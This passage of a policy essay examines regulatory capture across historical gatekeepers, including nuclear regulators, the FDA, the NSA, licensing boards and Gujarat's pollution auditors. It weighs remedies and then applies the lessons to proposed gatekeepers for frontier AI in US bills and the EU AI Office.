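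A regulator's dependence on a firm's knowledge can also look like capture when it isn't. The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a mathematical model of a regulator in a very complex industry. As Moss and Carpenter explain, policy in such an industry may seem to favour the firms even when the regulator is trying to serve the public, because only the firms can supply the information it needs. The public may still be better off than under a ban or no regulation. Wallach doubts the model's assumption that firms fully understand the harm they might do to society. It is especially doubtful for AI, since developers discover many of their systems' abilities only by testing them.

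### Conflicting duties

In most of the cases, the gatekeeper had another duty or a business that conflicted with protecting the public. NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, the NSA both made and broke codes, and AI companies sell what they restrict. Most members of North Carolina's dental board had earned money from whitening teeth. Rosch adds that dues and fees from dentists and hygienists funded the board, and that candidates in a contested election could tell voters their positions on issues the board might have to decide.

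But a gatekeeper can be biased without such a conflict. The DEA had no cannabis business to protect, and most officials who classify documents have nothing to sell, but both refused too much out of fear of blame. The NRC dropped its order to shut down Davis-Besse almost 27 years after Congress had relieved it of the job of promoting nuclear power. A conflict doesn't always produce a bad decision, either. The NSA had a reason to sabotage the substitution tables in DES but didn't.

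### Secrecy and exposure

Secrecy helped hide mistakes in every case except the NRC's. Licensing boards discipline many doctors privately, NISA reviewed tsunami risks without keeping records, and the FDA long kept most of its rejection letters confidential. The NRC's files were mostly public, but the hole at Davis-Besse went unnoticed because nobody had inspected the lid properly.

Mistaken refusals are hard to detect even without secrecy. If a regulator rejects a reactor, nobody can observe how safe it would have been, whereas a reactor approved by mistake may eventually leak.

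The decisions took from about one year to 47 years to expose, and generally longer when the gatekeeper was more secretive. The NRC's inspector general criticised the Davis-Besse decision about a year after the agency made it, and House investigators reported on aducanumab 18 months after its approval. The Federal Trade Commission acted four years after the first teeth-whitening letters. Leaked documents strengthened the case against Dual EC after seven years, and Japan's parliament explained after 19 years why the safety guidelines did not account for long power cuts. The AEC's memo on human experiments stayed hidden for 47 years.

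Courts, journalists and whistleblowers made many of these criticisms, but some of the most effective critics were insiders. The NRC's inspector general works within the agency, and the panel that overrules classification decisions consists of officials who keep secrets themselves. Both could get the documents, and neither had made the decisions they were judging.

### Why some gatekeepers refuse too much and others too little

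Licensing boards exclude rivals because their members compete with the applicants, so each refusal protects the members' income. NISA regulated a few large companies that it expected to deal with for decades, while the people who would suffer from a lenient decision didn't know they were in danger. The DEA feared blame, and the few scientists it turned away had little political power.

Fear of blame can change a gatekeeper's behaviour quickly. Moss and Carpenter report that Gordon and Hafer's study of mine safety found that regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. The regulators may also have learned from the disasters, so the change doesn't prove that they were protecting themselves.

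A lot also depends on what happens if the gatekeeper does nothing. An existing reactor keeps running, but a proposed one stays unbuilt. A timid or overworked NRC would therefore be lenient with Davis-Besse and slow with NuScale, without favouring anybody. Similarly, a licensed doctor keeps the licence and a secret document stays secret. NIST left Dual EC in its standard for six years after researchers publicly described the back door.

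Inaction is therefore weak evidence of capture. Unusual effort by a gatekeeper is more suspicious. The North Carolina dentists had to write dozens of letters to stop businesses that were already operating, and the FDA had to find a different basis for approving aducanumab after its advisers rejected the first one. People need a reason to go to that much trouble, though it may be an honest one, such as a belief that the drug would work.

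### Cases chosen because they failed

The main objection to learning from these cases is that the six older ones are well known because something went wrong or somebody complained. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 gatekeepers are captured, and 20% of the captured ones and 5% of the honest ones have a public disaster. That makes 20 disasters at captured gatekeepers and 45 at honest ones. Somebody who studied only the disasters would find capture in 20 of 65 cases, or 31%, which is about three times the true rate of 10%. They would also miss the 80 captured gatekeepers that had no disaster.

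The choice of cases also depends on who complains. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that the interest groups involved in making an agency's rules are the most likely to accuse it publicly of capture. These groups have a stake in the outcome.

Researchers can make the problem worse by inferring capture from who benefited. Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects. But every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed", as the economist Roger Noll warned in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote. *Capturing History* (2014) points out that the method is also circular, because a purpose inferred from the theory can't serve as evidence for it.

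David Moss and Jonathan Decker's chapter is about the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed American radio stations. In 1927 the commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. The economist Thomas Hazlett treated the decision as a leading example of entry-barrier capture because it protected the stations already on the air.

According to Wallach, Moss and Decker found that Hazlett had relied heavily on one magazine, *Radio Broadcast*. Engineers worried that new channels would cause interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose their own frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter call the evidence of capture "essentially zero". Moss is judging his own research, but Richard John, writing in ProMarket in 2025, also accepts that every major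 group with money at stake wanted regulation.

Hazlett still thinks self-interest shaped early radio regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* reports his view that lawmakers and broadcasters were behind the Radio Act of 1927 because they wanted "more political discretion" over the airwaves. He could be right about the Act, which created the commission, but wrong about the commission's decision on frequencies.

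The Minerals Management Service looked like a much clearer case of capture. It regulated offshore drilling and also collected the government's oil and gas revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Investigators had already reported that some of the agency's staff accepted gifts from people in the industry and had sexual relationships with them. A month after the spill the Interior Department began to split up the agency, saying that its missions conflicted.

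Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, puts more weight on pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce energy than on capture, though he concedes that at first glance this was perhaps the clearest recent case of capture. When the agency opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to drilling, it was doing what most voters seemed to want. He also found that most of the misconduct had taken place in the unit that collected revenue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). That unit was based in Colorado, while the regulators worked mainly near the Gulf, and the two had trouble even sharing production figures.

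This only partly clears the agency. According to a news report cited by Carpenter and Moss, a federal investigation in May 2010 also found fraternising and drugs at an office in Louisiana. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency to Continue Negligent Offshore* (2017) maintains that the industry had long taken advantage of a weak regulator. Oil companies may also have helped create the political pressure by lobbying Congress, in which case industry influence worked through Congress as well as the agency.

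Carrigan also found that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average. This is better evidence about conflicting duties than any single famous disaster. But the difficulty of coordinating different tasks could also contribute to the poor performance, so splitting an agency may resolve the conflict while making coordination harder.

Some of the evidence from the older cases doesn't depend on picking institutions that failed either. Allensworth's count covers licensing boards across the country, though it shows only that they have the opportunity for capture. The AEC's memo proves that self-interested secrecy can happen, whether or not it is common.

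### How far the older cases apply to AI

AI changes much faster than reactors or medicines. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while even the quickest exposure above took about a year. A biased decision about who may use a model could therefore have its full effect before anyone discovers it. This speed also limits the harm from some refusals, because a company that can't get the best model in April may be able to buy an equally good one by the following spring.

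An AI company decides who may use its own product, whereas a drug company can't approve its own medicine. The closest older cases are the licensing boards and the NSA, but laws or government orders gave them public purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their charters name public purposes, but these are too broad to settle who should get a hacking tool. This makes it hard to say what would count as capture in a business whose investors expect it to make money.

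The fairest way to judge a restriction is by the reason the company gives for it. If the company says it is keeping a model from attackers, refusing a trustworthy competitor would be self-dealing, but charging a high price would not. Because the company loses sales when it refuses customers, it has less reason than the DEA to turn everyone away, but more reason to admit a risky customer who pays well.

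Access to an AI model is easy to revoke, at least while the model stays on the company's servers. In the first section's example, where approval brings a benefit of 10 or a harm of 90, the public should accept a risk of up to 10%. If the company could cut off a bad user after a third of the harm was done, the harm would fall to 30 and the acceptable risk would rise to 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. An honest AI gatekeeper can therefore admit some applicants sooner than an honest drug regulator could.

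Revoking access does little good if the user has already built a working attack. The ability to revoke it also gives the company lasting power over the people it admits. A security firm that depends on Mythos has a reason to avoid criticising Anthropic, whereas historians can't lose what they have learned from a declassified file.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what any of these gatekeepers can achieve. Encryption is the closest precedent, since American export controls couldn't stop foreigners from buying strong products made elsewhere. Anthropic found in testing that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws that Amazon had found using Fable 5.

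As open models improve, a mildly biased gate can become worse than no gate. Suppose a gate brings the public a benefit of 100, costs 40 to run and loses 20 to capture, for a net benefit of 40. If open models halve the benefit to 50 and nothing else changes, the result is a net loss of 10. An honest gate would still have a net benefit of 10. Capture has therefore gone from weak to strong, although the gatekeeper is no more biased than before.

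Open models also make it harder for gatekeepers to abuse their power, because a firm that is refused access can use an open model instead. They help least while they are still months behind the restricted models, which is also when a place on a partner list is worth the most.

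## Ways to keep gatekeepers honest, and how well they work

Researchers have rarely tested a remedy for capture in a controlled experiment. One exception was in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where four economists changed who chose and paid the people who checked factories for pollution.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose a customer. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

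The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put about half of them under new rules for two years:

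1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

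If each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invented ten readings would have about an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

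The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the average effect. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

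The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for them at the same time.

Honest reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Manufacturers had gone to court to end the audits, complaining that the board never acted on the reports, and in 2010 the High Court ordered the board to use them (Pande, 2016). The board approved the new system in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015 (3ie, 2019). Software now assigns the auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random assignment (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025), although Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises them for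 gaps in transparency and in the division of authority.

The regulator also needs penalties it is willing to use. *The Benign Big Gun* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that an agency whose only penalty is drastic will often impose no penalty at all, just as juries may acquit if they think the sentence is too harsh. The chapter recommends a "pyramid" of penalties that starts with persuasion and warnings and ends with closure. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of those with the most drastic powers almost never used them, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals.

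The Gujarat method works best when a second person can repeat the measurement. Japan's nuclear regulator could have checked the Hamaoka earthquake data this way. The method would help less with a judgement such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, because two honest reviewers may disagree.

### The revolving door

An official may also favour a firm, hoping to work there later. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for this among American patent examiners. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within small specialist groups, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. The study matched just over a million decisions from 2001 onwards to lists of where former examiners went to work. Nearly all of those who became patent practitioners joined law firms that file applications for inventors.

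Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The result held when the study compared how the same examiner treated different firms and accounted for some firms winning more patents from all examiners. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

These examiners were also lenient towards firms they never joined, so admiration for their future employers probably doesn't fully explain their leniency. Their grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

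The pattern differs at other agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2015 study which found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tended to hire the SEC's tougher lawyers. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to be strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) also concludes that the revolving door's effects vary by agency.

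The usual way to keep officials from favoring future employers is a cooling-off period, when former officials may not work for the industry they regulated or lobby their old agency. Suppose an industry job would pay $60,000 a year more than the government one for ten years. A two-year ban would reduce the gain from $600,000 to $480,000, which is still a strong reason to please a future employer. A lifetime ban would remove the temptation, but few specialists would accept a government job if it meant they could never work in the industry afterward.

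Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results don't by themselves justify restrictions on examiners' later employment, because a ban could discourage talented people from joining the patent office and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials don't need to strike a deal with a firm, because they can see from past hiring what behaviour firms reward, so there may be no secret agreement for a whistleblower to reveal.

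The Gujarat experiment suggests a cheaper approach. A second examiner could decide a random sample of applications again without knowing which law firm filed them. This could reveal leniency whatever its motive, and would leave officials free to change jobs. Supervisors already have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly sign whatever they receive.

### What independence costs

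Keeping officials away from an industry can also keep them from learning about it. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, recalls that associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked the FDA for trying to educate companies about the rules instead of punishing them. Yet education may prevent more harm than fines if most violations are honest mistakes. Officials who never talk to companies won't know which violations are honest mistakes.

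In *Regulatory capture and quality*, Tai (2016) uses a mathematical model to show that some openness to industry influence can improve rules. Firms in the model can spend money on lobbying that only shifts the regulator's preferences, or on activity that also produces useful information. If nothing can move the regulator, firms have less reason to pay for the information. The legislature therefore does best with a regulator who starts out more hostile to the industry than the legislature is, but whom firms can win over with good evidence.

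Suppose the legislature wants a rule with a strictness of 6 out of 10. An official who also wants 6 and never changes position will set it there, but the firms will give little help designing it. An official who starts at 7 and moves to 6 in response to the firms' research gives the legislature the strictness it wanted and a better-designed rule. This depends on choosing the right official, because one who moves to 4, or who responds to flattery as readily as to research, could leave the public worse off than the official who never moves.

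A gatekeeper can reduce the trade-off by building its own expertise. Moss and Carpenter report that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found that the health agencies' scientific competence had helped them stay more independent. Outside academics can also help, though the economist Luigi Zingales warns that industries may capture them too.

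### A public-interest group at the table

Another approach is to have a third party monitor dealings between the regulator and the firm. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) begins with the dilemma that repeated dealings between the same people build trust but also encourage capture. Trust matters because regulation often works best when the firm follows the spirit of the law and the regulator forgives small lapses. Rotating officials makes capture harder but also prevents this cooperation, and frequent rotation did not save Japan's nuclear regulator from capture.

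Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. If leniency is worth 100 to a firm and winning over the regulator costs 60, the firm will try to win it over. If the firm must also spend 60 to win over the group, the total cost is 120, which is more than leniency is worth.

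But a group with little money might settle for a donation of 30, which would leave the firm ahead by 10. Drug companies, for example, give money to many patient groups. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to make the seat contestable, so that rival groups can expose and replace a group that has sold out. The rivals don't need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s Australia's federation of consumer organisations had representatives on only about 50 technical standards committees at a time, but it could ask other committees for their drafts and minutes, and join them later if it saw a problem.

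Somebody still has to choose the group, and a captured government could choose one that wouldn't object. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting voters decide through elections, or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. They also accept that some capture is desirable, for instance when it stops an agency from punishing firms that are already cooperating. A zealous group could block that leniency as well as the harmful kind.

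Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence. Moss and Carpenter summarise research by Daniel Schwarcz suggesting that consumer representatives are most effective when they have a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. They also need to be involved early. In the latest talks on drug companies' fees, FDA officials gave consumer groups an overview of an agreement that negotiators had already drafted.

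### Dividing power among regulators

Splitting the job between two regulators is another way to make capture more expensive. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, model regulators who may hide what they know about a firm in return for a bribe. The government can prevent this by paying a regulator at least as much for the truth as the firm would pay for silence.

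Dividing the work between regulators might help. Suppose a regulator's silence is worth 100 to the firm in some cases and 40 in others. A single regulator who knows everything can demand the full 100 when silence is worth that much, so the government must offer 100 for the truth. A regulator who sees only half of the information may not know which case it is, and so can demand only 40 to be sure that the firm will accept. The government can then offer less for the truth.

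The benefit depends on how the regulators' decisions combine. Suppose each of two regulators would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous applications and wrongly refuse 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Who must approve | Dangerous applications approved | Safe applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 20% |
| Both regulators | 4% | 36% |
| Either one, at the applicant's choice | 36% | 4% |

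American savings banks could choose their supervisor, and they got a lenient one. By contrast, a scientist who wanted to test cannabis needed three agencies to cooperate, and any of them could stop the study. Dividing power therefore works better on a gatekeeper that approves too much than on one that refuses too much.

Two regulators may also make the same mistakes. Japan had both a nuclear safety agency and a separate safety commission before the Fukushima accident, and the power companies influenced both. Moss and Carpenter add that dividing a small pool of experts between two agencies could leave each more dependent on the industry. That objection applies less to splitting a dual mandate, as Congress did with the Atomic Energy Commission, because that kind of split is meant to remove a conflicting duty rather than duplicate a check.

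### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

Published criteria let outsiders check a gatekeeper's decisions against them. The Tennessee panel that returned a drug-dealing doctor's licence had no guidelines on penalties, while British medical tribunals have to explain their decisions with reference to public guidance. The political scientist Steven Croley argues, in work that Moss and Carpenter discuss, that open procedures help weaker groups most, because industry would find out what an agency was planning even without them. But criteria can be too vague to rule anything out, and incumbents may lobby for criteria that only they can meet.

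Written reasons make an appeal easier, because a court can check them against the evidence. The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill, writing in the same volume, thinks courts are good at spotting decisions with weak logic or evidence, and that judges with lifetime tenure are harder to capture than regulators. But a court can't act until somebody with the right to sue does so. Refused applicants have a strong reason to appeal, while the people a false approval might harm often don't know about it. Appeals therefore correct false refusals more often than false approvals. This can push a gatekeeper towards leniency unless members of the public can challenge approvals too, as they can at the NRC. Active state supervision of licensing boards avoids the wait, since a state official can veto a decision before anyone sues.

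An agency's inaction is harder to challenge in court than its actions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the courts to make the FDA act against executions that used drugs it had approved only for medical purposes. The Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying a decision that the law requires, but this is slow, as applicants to grow cannabis for research found.

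Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz suggest in the same volume that the White House office that reviews regulations should also ask agencies why they haven't acted. They think the office is hard for any one industry to capture because it deals with every industry. It protects much less against political capture, since it works for the president.

A law can also specify what happens if the gatekeeper does nothing. Until 1962 silence from the FDA meant approval, and thalidomide might have gone on sale if Frances Kelsey had not kept objecting. Treating silence as refusal would prevent that, but then a timid agency could reject an application without giving a reason. It is safer to have another official decide if the agency misses a deadline.

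### Devil's advocates, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Kwak proposes that agencies employ devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. This could help against cultural capture, because officials who all trust the same industry may not notice that they are making an assumption. But experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001 suggest that a person who sincerely disagrees provokes more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. An agency may also ignore its dissenters. The FDA approved aducanumab although one of its statisticians had disagreed with the favourable analysis. Requiring agencies to publish such dissents would at least make them harder to ignore.

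Inspectors general can demand an agency's documents but can't reverse its decisions. The NRC's commissioners rejected nearly all of their inspector general's findings on the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Still, the agency had not written down an account of its decision about the plant, and his report gave one to Congress and the public.

Whistleblowers often know about misconduct before inspectors do, but they risk their careers by reporting it. Japanese officials gave Kei Sugaoka's name to the power company he had accused. Legal protection makes retaliation riskier for employers, but they can often claim another reason for it.

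Rewarding whistleblowers seems to help. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In a 2010 study of fraud at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where such suits are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. A gatekeeper's biased refusal usually costs the government nothing, so this law offers no reward for exposing one.

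### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces somebody to justify keeping a rule or an agency. In 1976 Colorado passed the first state "sunset" law, which would close agencies, including licensing boards, unless the legislature renewed them. Many states copied it. Yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight examples of a state ceasing to license an occupation in the previous 40 years. The professions defended their licences, and hardly anybody argued against them.

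An expiry date on a gatekeeper's powers or funding can give the industry it regulates more influence over it. Drug companies, for example, negotiate the FDA's goals each time its authority to collect fees from them comes up for renewal. Expiry dates work better for single decisions, such as keeping a document secret, if the gatekeeper can continue its work without a renewal.

### When the evidence is secret

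Press scrutiny and public comment lose most of their effect when outsiders can't see the evidence. A public-interest group would need security clearances to see it, and the government decides who gets them. Courts can read secret files in private, but in *Reynolds* the Supreme Court chose not to. Published criteria still help a little, because applicants can see which requirements they have to meet.

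Repeat checks still work on secret material if the checker has a clearance. The FBI must ask a special court for permission to wiretap suspected spies in the United States, and the court normally hears only the government's side. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that he had compared 25 of these applications with the FBI's own files. He found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of them, with an average of about 20 per application. The department later reviewed 29 applications and told the court that only two of the errors were material. Even so, the inspector general's check uncovered careless work that neither the targets nor the public could have seen.

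Since 2015, the same court has also been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in important cases, but the judges decide when to call them. Appeals can work in secret too, as the classification appeals panel shows.

Expiry dates on secrecy do not require an outsider to step in. Since the 1990s, US presidential orders have automatically declassified most historically important documents after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. Officials must therefore act to keep a document secret, rather than to release it. Release after 25 years comes too late to correct a decision while it still matters, though less sensitive files could have a shorter period.

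Officials who check the government from inside have only as much independence as the people who can dismiss them allow. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

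## Proposed gatekeepers for frontier AI

AI companies will try to shape any new gatekeeper, much as drug companies help set the FDA's goals. Two recent studies looked at how AI companies influence AI policy.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. None of these experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards some risks and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

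Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about strict ones that keep out newcomers, and only three discussed the effect of regulation on competition. One said rules could hardly add a barrier when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Another said developers' products were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true.

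Interviews show what informed people believe, and a prepared list may suggest answers to them. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on the public interest, which an accuser must state first under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from bribery to hyping a technology, and looks for them in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned influence over regulation. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters coverage from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The researchers recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

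These numbers depend heavily on the method. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list also includes companies' public complaints about unfair rules, so a justified complaint would add to the total. Birhane and colleagues say the results can't show whether any mechanism changed a regulation.

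Both studies mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who took a stake in the AI company Mistral. Two of the experts said he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. To prove capture, somebody would also have to show that his lobbying weakened the Act and that this left the public worse off.

### Whether AI companies want strict or weak rules

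In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf warns that safety rules could do harm if the industry captured them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for the view that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A captured regulator might demand tests that only the largest developers can afford. It might also certify a dangerous model as safe, leading customers to take fewer precautions than they would without the certification.

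R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a similar argument using the theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their illegal sales. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers would be large developers that profit from rules their smaller rivals can't meet. One piece of evidence for this is that in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models.

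The usual reply is that AI companies more often want weaker rules. Wei and colleagues cite reports that companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills described below, and argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. His article is an opinion piece, but it describes a safety-minded company asking for less regulation than Congress was already considering.

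The ideal licence for an incumbent is one that newcomers struggle to get and that requires the incumbent to do only what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. Companies are also likely to pass tests they write themselves, and *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that they can use their own evaluations and alignment techniques to direct regulators' attention.

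### Four designs

The main proposals differ in who would check the developers and who could challenge the result:

| Design | Who chooses the checkers | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Commerce Department, with outside testers under two of the three bills | Taxpayers or developers, as Congress decides | The regulator and the testers | Normally the developer, in court |
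| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU taxpayers | The Commission and experts it appoints | The developer, in EU courts |
| Industry-funded body | The body itself, under government oversight | AI companies | The body's experts | At FINRA, its members, to a federal agency and then a court |
| Competing private regulators | The developer, from a list the government approves | The developer | The regulator it chose | Depends on the terms of the government's approval |

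### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three bills before Congress would create a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July. It required independent audits and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place.

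Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, so if it passed into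 law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The commerce secretary, however, would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders.

Placing evaluators inside companies would make the government less dependent on what developers choose to report. It would also expose the evaluators to cultural capture. Rotating them often would weaken their ties to the company but leave them with less expertise, as in Japan.

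The independence of outside auditors depends on how they are chosen and paid. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If each developer picks and pays its own, the auditors will have the same incentives that Gujarat's pollution auditors had before the experiment. Congress could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

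All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business, which would create another dual mandate. The president can also dismiss the commerce secretary at will. In June the department restricted Fable 5 without explaining its security concern. A statute with published standards would let a court review whether the secretary had followed them. A commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss would offer more protection, though the removal of Christopher Hanson from the NRC shows that this protection may also fail.

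State laws would provide some protection if a federal regulator were captured. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three federal bills would override stronger state rules.

More proposals are likely. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

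### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator for general-purpose AI models, the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers don't need the office's permission to release a model. It works more like an inspector, with powers set out publicly in the AI Act.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, especially after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

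The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

Taxpayers fund the European AI Office, and developers can't choose who evaluates them. But the Commission also wants a larger European AI industry, and the AI Act's stated aims include promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI as well as protecting safety and rights. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings that senior Commission figures held on AI in 2023 were with the industry. These meetings give companies more chances to present their case than anyone else gets, but they don't prove capture, since a regulator has to talk to the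 companies that build the models.

### An industry-funded body

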